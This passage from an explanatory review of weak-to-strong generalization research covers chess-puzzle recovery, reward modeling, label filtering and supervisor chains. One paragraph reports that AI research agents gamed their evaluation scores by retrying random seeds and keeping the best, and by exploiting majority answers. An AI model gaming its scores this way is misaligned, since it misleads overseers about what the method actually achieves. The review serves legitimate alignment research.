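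The paper also reports recovery, but measures it from the untrained student's accuracy instead of the supervisor's. Since the untrained student's accuracy is zero, this figure is the trained student's accuracy divided by the ceiling. It is 71%, 96%, 74%, 91% and 96% for the Qwen students from smallest to largest, and 92%, 70% and 70% for the OLMo students. The table below lists the paper's accuracies and the recovery calculated from them with the supervisor's accuracy as the baseline, as in the 2023 experiment.

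| Supervisor | Student size | Student accuracy, naive (%) | Ceiling (%) | Recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B (6.9%) | 0.6B | 10.6 | 14.9 | 46 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (6.9%) | 1.7B | 22.1 | 23.0 | 94 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (6.9%) | 4B | 27.0 | 36.3 | 68 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (6.9%) | 8B | 33.7 | 37.0 | 89 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (6.9%) | 14B | 38.1 | 39.9 | 95 |
| OLMo2-1B (28.5%) | 1B | 34.7 | 37.7 | 67 |
| OLMo2-1B (28.5%) | 7B | 37.0 | 52.9 | 35 |
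| OLMo2-1B (28.5%) | 13B | 38.3 | 54.5 | 38 |

Recovery in the Qwen family is uneven, but it is twice as high for the largest student as for the smallest, so the 2023 decline does not reappear there. In the OLMo family, recovery falls by about half between the first two students and then levels off, which looks more like the 2023 result.

That drop depends entirely on the first OLMo student, which is the same size as its supervisor. When the supervisor and ceiling are the same size, the gap between them exists only because one trained on 10,000 true labels and the other on 50,000. Without the same-size students, OLMo recovery is flat at 35% and 38%, and Qwen recovery falls from 94% to 68%, then rises to 95%.

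Much of the difference between the families comes from their ceilings, the accuracy students reach when trained on true labels. The two largest students solve almost the same share of puzzles, 38.1% and 38.3%, but Qwen3-14B recovers 95% of its gap and OLMo2-13B recovers 38%, mostly because Qwen3-14B's ceiling is only 39.9% while OLMo2-13B's is 54.5%. From 4B to 14B, the Qwen student gains 11.1 points while its ceiling rises by only 3.6, so the student nearly catches up.

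The low ceilings could be hiding a decline in recovery if the larger Qwen models can do much better than they do after training on 50,000 random puzzles. There is some evidence that they can, because Qwen3-14B reaches 48.2% in the same paper when trained by another method, described below. If each ceiling is replaced with the highest accuracy that Uzunoğlu and colleagues report for that model under any training, recovery becomes 43%, 74%, 63%, 81% and 76% from smallest to largest. Recovery now falls slightly between the two largest models, but there is still no general decline.

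### Why the later result may differ

The students' starting points are the clearest difference from the 2023 experiment. OpenAI's base models could already solve puzzles in the format they were tested on, so bad labels could make them worse. The Qwen and OLMo students started at zero, mostly because they had not learned how to answer. Even a label with the wrong move can help a model learn to read a list of pieces and reply with a move, as long as the move is legal and correctly written. Once the model can do that, it can use whatever chess it picked up in pretraining.

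Results with different amounts of training data fit this account. With true labels, Qwen3-4B solved 1.6% of the puzzles after training on 1,000 examples and 4.0% after 5,000, but 28.4% after 10,000. The jump suggests that the model first needs thousands of examples to learn the task's format. Accuracy was higher at 25,000 examples (38.7%) than at 50,000 (36.3%), another reason to treat the ceilings as approximate.

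A supervisor with 6.9% accuracy training a student to 38.1% is less surprising if finetuning mainly teaches the format. The supervisor's training labels may also have been more than 6.9% accurate. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network to predict which of this supervisor's labels were correct, and its mean squared error on held-out puzzles was 0.113. If 6.9% of those labels had been correct, predicting 6.9% every time would have given an error of only 0.064. The network separates right labels from wrong ones well enough that its error should have been lower than that. Either the held-out set had an unusually large share of correct labels, or the supervisor was more accurate on it than on the test puzzles. A higher supervisor accuracy would lower recovery most for the smallest Qwen student and least for the largest, so correcting for it would make the Qwen trend steeper and would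 not restore the decline.

The Qwen models also cover a much narrower range of sizes. The largest student has about 23 times as many parameters as its supervisor. By EleutherAI's rule for estimating compute, that is a roughly 540-fold difference in compute, compared with about ten million-fold for OpenAI's models. If a decline takes several orders of magnitude to develop, it could be missing from the newer data because the students are too small.

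Training also differed in ways unrelated to chess, such as one pass over the data instead of five. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tried several settings for generating moves and kept the best accuracy for each model, whereas Burns and colleagues always took the most likely move. The newer experiment shows that recovery on chess puzzles doesn't always fall as the student grows, but it changed too many things at once to show that the 2023 trend was wrong.

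### Filtering the supervisor's labels

*Trust Functions* is mainly about a method for choosing which weak labels to use. The method relies on the supervisor's internal activations, which are the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer. These can contain information about whether the answer is right. For chess, the method has three steps.

1. The supervisor answers a set of puzzles for which the true labels are available. For each answer, the researchers save the activations in its last layer at the final token of the move.
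2. They train a small network, the trust function, to predict from these activations whether the move matches the true label.
3. The supervisor labels a large pool of other puzzles. The trust function scores each label, and the student trains on the 50,000 with the highest scores.

On held-out puzzles, about 95% of the labels selected this way were correct for the Qwen supervisor and 93% for the OLMo supervisor. If the Qwen supervisor is right on only 6.9% of puzzles, it would have to label about 690,000 of them to produce enough correct answers for a set this clean.

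The trust function also needs true labels to train on. In a separate test on chess, the area under its ROC curve was 0.76 with 100 labeled puzzles, 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000, where 0.5 is chance. The labeled puzzles came from the same source as the puzzles it had to filter. A trust function trained on chess and applied to multiple-choice questions scored only 0.56. Uzunoğlu and colleagues could train it on one question-answering or mathematics benchmark and use it on another of the same format, but in chess it needs true labels for the task the student is learning.

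Anyone who has 50,000 labeled puzzles could also train the student on them directly. Qwen3-14B did better with the filtered weak labels than with the true labels (44.1% against 39.9%), but OLMo2-13B did much better with the true labels (54.5% against 41.5%).

Filtering raised recovery at every size but affected the trend differently in the two families. For the Qwen students, recovery was 108%, 115%, 97%, 103% and 113% from smallest to largest. It was near or above the ceiling at every size, whereas under naive finetuning it rose unevenly with size. For the OLMo students, recovery was 97%, 52% and 50%, so it still dropped after the first student.

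In the OLMo experiment, a student trained on filtered labels that were 93% correct still missed about half of the improvement that true labels would have given, so label errors alone are unlikely to explain the shortfall. The choice of puzzles probably matters too, since the filter can keep only puzzles that the small supervisor solves, and a large student may need harder ones to reach its ceiling. Uzunoğlu and colleagues show that, with the Qwen supervisor, the filter favors lower-rated puzzles.

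To test how much this preference for easy puzzles contributes, they also trained students on randomly drawn puzzles that matched the filtered set's mix of difficulty, with labels about as inaccurate as in the naive condition. Compared with naive training, this raised accuracy by 2.7 points for both the 1.7B and 4B students, but lowered it by 1.0 point for the 8B student and 2.2 points for the 14B student. Easier puzzles thus seem to help smaller students and hurt larger ones, which would push the trend with student size downward even if the labels were equally good.

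Recoveries above 100% mean that the filtered student beat the ceiling model, which trained on true labels for randomly chosen puzzles. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the filtered puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the true labels, Qwen3-14B reached 43.6%, close to the 44.1% it had reached with the supervisor's moves. Most of the advantage over the ceiling therefore comes from which puzzles the student trains on. The small remaining difference may arise because the listed solution is not always the strongest move. The chess engine Stockfish often rated the supervisor's move above the listed solution when the two differed.

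### Chains in later work

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also tried the bootstrapping idea, with each Qwen student supervising the next. The table compares these chains with direct training by the 0.6B supervisor.

| Student | Naive, direct (%) | Naive, chain (%) | Filtered, direct (%) | Filtered, chain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 30.1 | 35.4 | 36.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.0 | 40.1 |
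| Qwen3-14B | 38.1 | 39.1 | 44.1 | 48.2 |

Without filtering, the chain helped at every size, and most for the 4B student, where direct training had left the largest gap to the ceiling. This agrees with the 2023 explanation that small steps are useful where a big one recovers little. The gains at the two larger sizes were small, at 0.5 and 1.0 points, and the paper's significance tests don't cover them because they compare only filtered students with ceiling models. With filtering, the chain's advantage grew from 1.5 points at 4B to 4.1 at 14B. The filtered chain also beat a single filtered step from an 8B supervisor to the 14B student, which reached 46.1%.

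Results outside chess are less encouraging. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) tests a chain from a weak model through GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o mini. The last two were finished chat models, so they already had abilities to lose. The chain was meant to pass on a style of answering without making the final model less accurate. It gave some protection against lost accuracy but, according to the paper, still did too much damage to the stronger model. The zero-shot comparison showed the same kind of loss in chess.

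*Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) finds that a chain of transfers can do worse than one direct transfer. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities the supervisor assigns to each token in them. With a 0.5B-parameter supervisor trained by reinforcement learning, a 7B student reached 72.7% through direct transfer and between 70.0% and 71.3% through chains. A 14B student reached 77.7% through direct transfer and 76.8% through a chain. Longer chains did slightly worse than shorter ones.

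The paper's explanation is that a supervisor with a higher score helps only if it offers the student new capabilities. An intermediate model that has learned everything from the first supervisor may have none to offer, even if it is more accurate. In the inequality above, a higher $A$ then doesn't help because $r$ falls by more than enough to cancel it.

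## Reward modeling: recovery stays low at every student size

In OpenAI's third experiment, the student learns to predict which of two chatbot responses a person preferred. RLHF depends on such a reward model because people can't rate every response an assistant produces during training. Developers train the reward model on a limited number of human comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to make the assistant write responses the reward model scores highly. Burns and colleagues left out the reinforcement learning and measured only how often the reward model agreed with people.

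### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Each item contains a conversation that ends with a message from the user, two candidate responses, and a label for the one that a human labeler preferred. To turn a language model into a reward model, Burns and colleagues replaced its final layer with one that outputs a single number, the score of a response. The model reads the conversation $d$ once with response $c_1$ and once with response $c_2$. Its predicted probability that the labeler preferred $c_2$ is

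$$P(c_2 \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\big(r(d,c_2) - r(d,c_1)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5. If $c_2$ scores 1.5 and $c_1$ scores 0.5, the difference of 1 gives a probability of 0.73. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same probability, because only the difference counts. The model gets a pair right if the preferred response has the higher score, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

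With true labels, the target for each pair is 1 or 0. The weak labels are soft, as in text classification, so the target is the supervisor's probability. If that probability is 0.6, the student's loss on the pair is smallest when its two scores differ by about 0.4.

### Recovery in the 2023 experiment

The comparisons came from several private datasets that OpenAI used to train reward models for ChatGPT. Students usually recovered about 10% of the performance gap between supervisor and ceiling. Recovery almost never exceeded 20%, even when the student had used only slightly more compute than its supervisor. It stayed roughly constant as the gap between the two models widened. These percentages are rounded summaries of plotted curves, and Burns and colleagues don't state the accuracies behind them.

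If recovery stays at 10%, a 10-point rise in the ceiling adds only one point to the student's accuracy. On a plot, this would look much like the flat accuracy curves for chess under the smallest supervisors. The two tasks differ most clearly at small gaps between supervisor and student, where recovery could exceed 40% on chess but starts near 10% on reward modeling, which leaves it little room to fall.

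The range of student sizes may also be narrower here. In their main results chart, Burns and colleagues use GPT-4 as the student for text classification and chess, but a GPT-3.5-level model for reward modeling. They list the contrast between text classification and reward modeling as an open question.

### Generative finetuning

One method, which Burns and colleagues call generative finetuning, did raise recovery on this task. It adds a training step before the student sees any weak labels. This step is meant to increase the task's salience, meaning how readily the model's existing representations yield the concept that the task needs. They cite earlier work in which a language model trained to predict the text of online reviews developed a clear internal representation of sentiment.

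1. Take all the conversations and responses in the comparison data and discard the human preferences.
2. Finetune the base model to predict the text of every response, including those that labelers ranked worst.
3. Replace the final layer and train the model on the supervisor's labels as before.

Developers commonly start a reward model from a language model they have already finetuned on examples of good responses. Generative finetuning is similar but needs no new data. Since the student trains on both preferred and rejected responses, the text shouldn't in principle reveal which ones people preferred.

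Generative finetuning also helps models trained on true labels, so Burns and colleagues applied it to the ceiling model too. Against this higher ceiling, it still raised recovery by about 10 to 20 percentage points.

Some of that increase could be a product of the formula. In this comparison, the student and the ceiling model had the extra step but the supervisor did not. If the step adds the same amount $\delta$ to the student and the ceiling, recovery becomes

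$$\frac{(S-W)+\delta}{(C-W)+\delta},$$

which is higher than before whenever the student is below its ceiling. With a supervisor at 60%, a student at 61% and a ceiling at 70%, recovery is 10%. One extra point for both student and ceiling raises it to 18%, although the student is still nine points short. Burns and colleagues also ran a version in which the supervisors had the extra step too. Recovery still rose, so this effect can't explain the whole gain.

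Burns and colleagues got the highest recovery by also stopping each student's training when its accuracy on true labels peaked. This helps because students far larger than their supervisor often become less accurate later in training. Early stopping alone usually added about 5 points, and the combination reached roughly 30% to 40% recovery, which they consider competitive with the results for text classification and chess. However, a developer without true labels could not find that stopping point.

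Burns and colleagues point out that generative finetuning also has a possible leak. People or stronger models wrote some of the responses in the data, so a student that learns to predict them may pick up abilities from better writers than itself. Someone supervising a model more capable than any person would have no text from better writers. Collecting responses only from weaker models would remove the problem, but the team left that for future work.

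### Low recovery on public preference data

Later work has also found low recovery on public preference data. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues described an experiment at Anthropic with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. They trained on comparisons from the public datasets HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and tested on held-out items from both and on the benchmarks RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

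Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods: training on all the weak labels, training only on the confident ones, taking labels from the student's own zero-shot answers, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor judge. The best recovery was 23%.

Most of the baseline methods also recovered only around 20% on two other tasks, checking answers to math problems and checking computer code. These tasks have objectively correct answers, so low recovery isn't specific to human preferences. But it may partly reflect the fact that Wen and colleagues deliberately made all three datasets difficult. For example, they balanced correct and incorrect code at each level of difficulty so that a model couldn't infer correctness from difficulty.

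In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the researchers then gave the problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6, each with a different, loosely worded suggestion for where to start, such as reweighting the training data. The agents worked for five days, or about 800 hours combined, at a cost of roughly $18,000. Their best method recovered 97% of the gap on the preference task. Wen and colleagues describe five other methods, which recovered between 62% and 93%, including one at 78%.

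1. The untrained student chooses between the two responses under several wordings of the prompt, with the responses in both orders.
2. From these choices and the supervisor's confidence, the algorithm estimates how likely the supervisor's label is to be wrong on each pair.
3. It combines the supervisor's label with the student's own judgment into a revised probability.
4. The student trains on the revised labels, and its new predictions help to revise them again. The process runs for two rounds.

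This is much more than naive finetuning, because the student's own judgment changes the labels before training starts. The result suggests that the 4B model could already judge many of these comparisons and that training directly on the weak labels did not bring out this ability.

The 97% may overstate what a developer could achieve without true labels. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and each submission received a recovery score calculated from the true labels. Wen and colleagues found that agents exploited these scores, for instance by trying different random seeds and keeping the best. On the math task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so it could choose that answer without learning anything from the supervisor.

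Their best method also worked when transferred to math and code. Another method, which relied heavily on the student's zero-shot predictions, worked on math but failed on code. At production scale, with Claude Sonnet 4 and a different preference dataset, the 78% method improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. The model's choices between responses were too uncertain to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect this was because they only let the model answer with a single "A" or "B". This trial changed both the student and the data, so its weaker result doesn't show that larger students gain less.

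### When true labels add little

The Anthropic experiment doesn't show whether naive finetuning always recovers little on preference data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this question on six public datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. It paired a 1-billion-parameter Llama supervisor with an 8-billion-parameter Llama student, and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 supervisor with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student.

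The table gives their results for naive finetuning on held-out items from the training dataset. "Gap" is the ceiling accuracy minus the supervisor's, and "gain" is the student's accuracy minus the supervisor's, both in percentage points. The gaps are calculated from the published accuracies or from the gains and recoveries.

| Dataset | Llama gap | Llama gain | Llama recovery (%) | Qwen gap | Qwen gain | Qwen recovery (%) |
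|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 5.31 | 1.71 | 32 | 3.49 | −3.06 | −88 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 3.17 | 3.13 | 99 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 173 |
| UltraFeedback | 2.37 | 1.74 | 73 | 0.46 | −0.41 | −89 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 2.52 | 3.09 | 123 | 0.92 | 1.48 | 161 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.36 | 4.91 | 146 | 0.08 | 0.82 | about 1,000 |
| RAIL | 1.85 | 1.03 | 56 | 2.67 | −0.51 | −19 |

All six Llama students recovered far more than 10%, and two beat their ceilings, by 0.57 and 1.55 points of accuracy. The Qwen results range from −89% to about 1,000%. With test sets of 915 to 2,332 pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.9 to 1.6 points. Most of the gaps between supervisor and ceiling are only one to three times that size, so most of these recovery percentages are weak evidence.

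Even when trained on true labels, an 8B model was at most 5.3 points more accurate than a much smaller one on these datasets, and sometimes hardly better. Gaps this small make it impossible to measure how recovery changes with student size.

Recovery may also have been higher because both Llama models are "Instruct" versions, which Meta had already finetuned to follow instructions, whereas OpenAI started from base models. That finetuning may have prepared the Llama students to judge chat responses, as generative finetuning did for OpenAI's students.

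Le and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether students trained on one preference dataset do well on other datasets with the same broad aim. The datasets differ considerably. For example, HelpSteer3 contains graded preferences from several human annotators, while UltraFeedback takes its preferences from GPT-4's evaluations. On average, the naive student was 1.01 points below the ceiling on the dataset it was trained on. On a new dataset, it was 6.37 points below a model trained on that dataset's true labels.

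Weak supervision caused little of the larger shortfall. When Le and colleagues trained the student on true labels from the original dataset, it still fell 5.22 points short on the new one. Replacing them with weak labels widened the gap by another 1.15 points, about as much as on the original dataset. The poor transfer therefore comes mostly from moving between preference datasets, and better labels from the same source would not fix it.

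To reduce the extra performance loss from weak labels, Le and colleagues penalized the student when its internal activations moved away from those of the pretrained model. On new datasets, this loss fell from 1.15 points to 0.23. On HelpSteer3, the penalty raised recovery from 32% to 67% for the Llama student and from −88% to about 10% for the Qwen student.

### Scoring what the student writes

A different measure of success reverses the 2023 finding. In *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2025) used OPT-125M, which has 125 million parameters, to supervise four students from the same family with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. They trained the students to write responses instead of scoring them, using direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one, and doesn't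 need a separate reward model.

The supervisor trained on human comparisons between pairs of texts and then labeled other pairs. Each student trained on the supervisor's labels, and a copy of it trained on human labels for the same pairs. A separate, large reward model then scored the text each student generated. The table shows average scores for dialogue (the HH-RLHF dataset) and for summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR).

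| Student | Dialogue, weak labels | Dialogue, human labels | Summaries, weak labels | Summaries, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 4.84 | 4.63 | 3.29 | 2.71 |
| OPT-2.7B | 5.59 | 5.39 | 3.76 | 3.45 |
| OPT-6.7B | 6.65 | 6.19 | 4.03 | 3.83 |
| OPT-13B | 6.91 | 6.69 | 4.42 | 4.17 |

Students trained on weak labels outscored those trained on human labels in all eight comparisons, by a margin that shows no consistent trend with student size. Tao and Li don't calculate recovery, but it would be above 100% at every size if the supervisor's own text scored below that of the students trained on human labels. This seems likely because the supervisor is so small.

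Tao and Li argue that this challenges the conclusion of Burns and colleagues, and that accuracy on human preference labels is a questionable measure because the labels are noisy. Noise alone is a poor explanation for low recovery, though. If a fraction $e$ of the test labels is flipped at random, an accuracy of $A$ becomes, on average,

$$(1-e)A + e(1-A) = e + (1-2e)A.$$

Randomly flipping a fraction $e$ of the test labels, with $e$ below one half, multiplies both the gap between supervisor and ceiling and the student's gain by $1-2e$. Recovery stays the same, but the smaller gap makes it harder to measure. Noise in the test set could produce low recovery only if it were related to the errors the models make.

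The reward model's scores also depend surprisingly little on which response the labels favor. The supervisor agreed with the human labels on 60.6% of pairs. Tao and Li also trained OPT-1.3B only on pairs where the supervisor disagreed with the human labels, so every training label contradicted the human preference. Its score still rose by 1.79 over the pretrained model, about two-thirds of the 2.61 gain from training on all the weak labels.

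This is partly because the disagreements were often close calls. In 44.3% of disagreements, the large reward model scored the supervisor's choice higher than the human's. Each student was also finetuned on the text of the chosen responses before DPO, and even the worse response in a pair may be better than what an untrained base model would write. A score that improves this much under contradictory labels is a poor measure of the damage from weak supervision. Tao and Li's results are good evidence that a tiny model's labels can be useful for training chatbots, but they don't contradict the low recovery in predicting human preferences.

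### Student size on public data

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains reward models on CAI-Harmless, a public dataset of comparisons about harmlessness. It uses four sizes of GPT-2 and four models from the open-weight Pythia family, which range from 70 million to 1 billion parameters. Supervisors and students predict preferences with the same sigmoid formula as in OpenAI's experiment, but train on only 4,000 comparisons at a time.

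*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) also uses GPT-2 and Pythia models, on CAI-Harmless and HH-RLHF. Larger students were more accurate under a fixed supervisor, which could happen whether recovery rose, stayed flat or fell. The experiment mainly compares training losses, and even with the better-performing ones, the GPT-2 student was less accurate than its supervisor in 2 of 12 settings.

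A student can also become stronger through more pretraining without getting larger. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), which also uses preference data, examines this with 317 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-7B and 154 of Pythia-6.9B.

No one appears to have published a retest of the flat recovery curve on public preference data. A retest would need students of several sizes under one supervisor and a dataset on which the ceiling keeps rising well above the supervisor. Most of the datasets that Le and colleagues used don't meet the second requirement. For now, the only evidence that recovery stays flat as the student grows comes from OpenAI's private comparisons.

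## Differences in scoring and training between the three experiments

Burns and colleagues trained and scored their students differently in each of the three experiments, so the size trends may differ partly because of procedure rather than the tasks. The table lists the main differences. An epoch is one pass over the training data.

| | Text classification | Chess puzzles | Reward modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
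| Weak labels | Soft | Hard | Soft |
| Answer | One of two | A move, written out | One of two responses |
| Epochs | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Examples per training step | 32 | 32 | 220 |
| Early stopping | By accuracy on weak labels | None | None |
| Result reported | Median of 22 datasets | One dataset | One mixture of datasets |
| Student in the headline chart | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-level |

The range of student sizes may differ too, as the last row suggests. If the full reward-modeling curves also end below GPT-4, they would not show any change that appears only at the largest size. That change could be a rise or a fall, so a shorter range doesn't bias the results toward either trend.

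### Soft and hard labels

A hard label leaves out the supervisor's uncertainty. Suppose the correct answer to an item is "yes", and the student gives it a probability of 0.8 while the supervisor gives it 0.45. Under cross-entropy, the gradient on the student's logit is the student's probability minus the target. That is 0.35 with the soft label and 0.8 with the hard label "no", which sets the target to 0. In chess, a supervisor might give its top move a probability of only 30%, but a student trained on hard labels would treat that move as certain.

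Hard labels probably do more damage to larger students, which more often already prefer a better move, so they would push the chess trend downward. Wu and Sahai (2024), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, offer some theoretical support for keeping the information that hard labels discard. They conclude from a simplified mathematical model that a student should learn from the supervisor's logits (the raw scores behind its probabilities) when they are available.

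But soft labels can't be enough to make recovery rise, because reward modeling used them and its recovery stayed flat. No published experiment appears to compare soft and hard labels at several student sizes.

### Two possible answers or many

When there are only two answers, a student that disagrees with a wrong label is always right. In chess, it may replace one bad move with another. Let $W$ be the supervisor's accuracy, $a$ the share of the supervisor's errors on which the student answers differently, and $b$ the share of its correct answers on which the student does so. If $q$ is the probability that a different answer to one of those errors is correct, the student's gain in accuracy is

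$$S - W = (1-W)\,a\,q - W\,b.$$

When a question has only two possible answers, a student that departs from a wrong answer always gives the right one, so $q = 1$. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, and the student departs from 20% of the supervisor's errors and 5% of its correct answers, the student's accuracy is 5 percentage points higher than the supervisor's. The gain falls to 1 point if only half of the student's replacements for wrong moves are correct ($q = 0.5$).

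Open-ended answers therefore make the supervisor harder to beat for a student of any size. They explain the downward trend less well, because a larger model should find the right replacement more often, and a rising $q$ by itself would raise recovery. Reward modeling has the same advantage as text classification in this respect, but its recovery is still low.

The new output layers also start from different weights. For text, Burns and colleagues initialized the two outputs with the base model's weights for the tokens "0" and "1", which are already somewhat related to a yes-or-no label. The reward model's single output started with the weights for an arbitrary token. A reward-modeling student may therefore spend more of its training learning what its output should represent, which could lower recovery. There is no obvious reason why this would affect larger students more.

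### Overfitting to the weak labels

A student can overfit to weak labels without seeing any example twice, because many of the supervisor's errors follow patterns. Once the student learns a pattern, it repeats the same kind of error on new items. This differs from the usual kind of overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. Burns and colleagues expect that naive finetuning on unlimited data would lead the student to imitate the supervisor perfectly, with a recovery of zero.

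During reward-model training, students' accuracy on true labels typically rose throughout when supervisor and student were close in size. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose at first, then began to fall well before the end of the single epoch. Stopping each run at its best point gained about 5 percentage points, though this figure may be slightly too high because it is based on the best of several noisy measurements.

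On text, recovery was 15 points higher when training stopped at the best point than when it ran to the end, and 10 points higher than when it stopped by weak labels. Stopping by weak labels therefore gained only about 5 points. This makes sense because that rule picks the point where the student best predicts the supervisor's labels on held-out items. A student that has learned the supervisor's error patterns predicts those labels well, even as its true accuracy falls.

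Overfitting is worst at large gaps between student and supervisor, so it should push the size trend downward in all three tasks. On text, the advantage of the best stopping point over stopping by weak labels grew to 15 points at large gaps, so the upward trend would probably be steeper with perfect stopping. With the confidence loss, this advantage was only about 5 points, so part of that method's benefit for large students may come from less overfitting. For reward modeling, perfect stopping might make the flat curve rise slightly, but the gain is too small to bring recovery near the level on text.

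Overfitting could matter most in chess. Each student trained on 250,000 labeled puzzles, counting repeats, without early stopping. A text dataset would need 125,000 weakly labeled items to match that in two epochs. However, Burns and colleagues don't report how accuracy on chess changed during training, so it's unclear how much of the decline would remain after one epoch. Larger chess students also agree less with their supervisor, which is hard to explain if the decline comes only from closer imitation.

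The early-stopping difference is slightly uncertain. The appendix to the 2023 paper specifies early stopping based on weak labels for text, but its discussion of agreement describes students trained without early stopping. Those may be separate runs. If the main text results also came from runs without early stopping, early stopping can't explain the rising trend.

Research on random labeling errors is a poor guide to the size of this effect, because a supervisor's errors contain patterns that a network can carry over to new examples, while random labels don't. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026), networks trained on 5,600 correctly labeled pictures of cats and dogs and 1,400 pictures of cars with random labels. Longer training did essentially no harm to the larger and deeper networks, and early stopping brought them no visible benefit.

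*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) offers a possible reason why accuracy rises before it falls. It proves that, in a simplified network with plenty of data, the student reaches a point early in training where it fits every correctly labeled example and none of the wrongly labeled ones. It also finds that early stopping isn't always necessary, because with little data a student that fits all the weak labels can have either low or high test error.

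### Less training, or none

One result suggests that the text trend doesn't depend heavily on these training choices. On seven of the text datasets, Burns and colleagues skipped finetuning and put five examples with weak labels into the student's prompt, so there were no epochs, stopping rule or weight changes. Accuracy was poor for smaller students but matched or exceeded naive finetuning for the largest. Small models are often bad at using examples in a prompt, though, so part of the increase with student size is unrelated to label quality.

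Uzunoğlu and colleagues' chess experiment is a limited test of how training-set size affects recovery. They trained Qwen3 students with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on filtered weak labels for different numbers of puzzles, and ceiling models on the same numbers of true labels. Measured from the supervisor's accuracy of 6.9%, recovery at 10,000 puzzles was 87% for the smaller student and 108% for the larger. The smaller student recovered more than the larger at 25,000 puzzles (121% versus 84%) and at 50,000 (115% versus 97%).

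The direction of the size trend therefore changed with the amount of data, although this compares only two students. Overfitting to errors probably isn't the cause, because about 95% of the filtered labels were correct. The ceilings also moved irregularly, and a few points of noise in a ceiling could account for much of the change. Still, a trend measured at one training-set size may not hold at another.

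### A median, a single dataset and a mixture

The text result is a median across datasets, and recovery can fall on some of them even when the median does not. The chess result comes from a single dataset, so comparing text with chess means comparing a typical dataset with one particular dataset.

For reward modeling, Burns and colleagues calculated a single accuracy over a mixture of datasets. Recovery on a mixture is an average of the recoveries on its parts, with each part weighted by its share of the test items multiplied by its gap between supervisor and ceiling. Suppose two equally large datasets have gaps of 2 and 18 points and recoveries of 80% and 10%. Their median recovery is 45%, but recovery on the mixture is 17%, because most of the total gap lies in the second dataset.

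Mixing datasets can also create a trend in recovery. If the ceiling rises mainly on the dataset with 10% recovery, recovery on the mixture falls even though it stays constant on each dataset. The same could happen within the chess data, which mixes easy and hard puzzles. A larger model trained on true labels may improve mostly on hard puzzles, where a weak supervisor's moves are least useful. Plotting recovery separately for each range of puzzle ratings would show whether this explains some of the decline.

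### How fast the ceiling rises

The student's absolute gain over the supervisor doesn't depend on the ceiling. Because the supervisor is fixed, plotting this gain gives the student's accuracy curve shifted down by a constant. The chess accuracy curves flatten, so most of the decline in recovery comes from the ceiling continuing to rise after the students have stopped improving. For example, if a student's gain stays constant while the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling grows fourfold, recovery falls from 40% to 10%.

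Text still differs from the other two tasks when measured by absolute gain. On text datasets where both recovery and the ceiling rise, the absolute gain must rise too. In reward modeling, recovery stays at 10%, but the gap grows, so the absolute gain is small but growing. The reward-modeling students therefore improve slowly, while the chess students stop improving.

Burns and colleagues plot the ceilings but don't list their values, so their slopes can't be compared precisely. A ceiling can be almost 100 points above guessing in chess, but at most 50 points above it in tasks with two balanced answers. Disagreement among the people who labeled the responses probably limits the ceiling for reward modeling further.

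In the later open-weight experiments, the ceiling rose by 25 points from the smallest to the largest Qwen3 student on both chess and a set of multiple-choice text benchmarks. For OLMo 2, it rose by 17 points on chess and 32 on the benchmarks. The ceiling therefore does not always rise faster with student size on chess than on text.

The choice of measure can also reverse the trend. Among the OLMo chess students, recovery fell from 67% to 38%, but gain over the supervisor rose from 6.2 to 9.8 points.

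### When the measure changes the direction

The effect of enlarging the student can depend on what researchers measure, even when the formula has no ceiling. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, for example, studies pretraining, where students learn to predict text from a mixture of real text and a teacher model's probabilities. It reports accuracy on 15 benchmarks and perplexity on two kinds of text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the correct next token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 10 represents about as much uncertainty as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

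The following figures compare a student with 8 billion parameters trained with a teacher to the same student trained without one. Teachers with 0.7, 1.7 and 3.8 billion parameters worsened the student's perplexity on text like the training data by 3.2%, 1.9% and 0.6%, respectively, but improved it on other kinds of text by 1.4%, 3.4% and 4.8%. Benchmark accuracy fell by 0.3% with the smallest teacher and rose by 0.6% and 1.8% with the other two.

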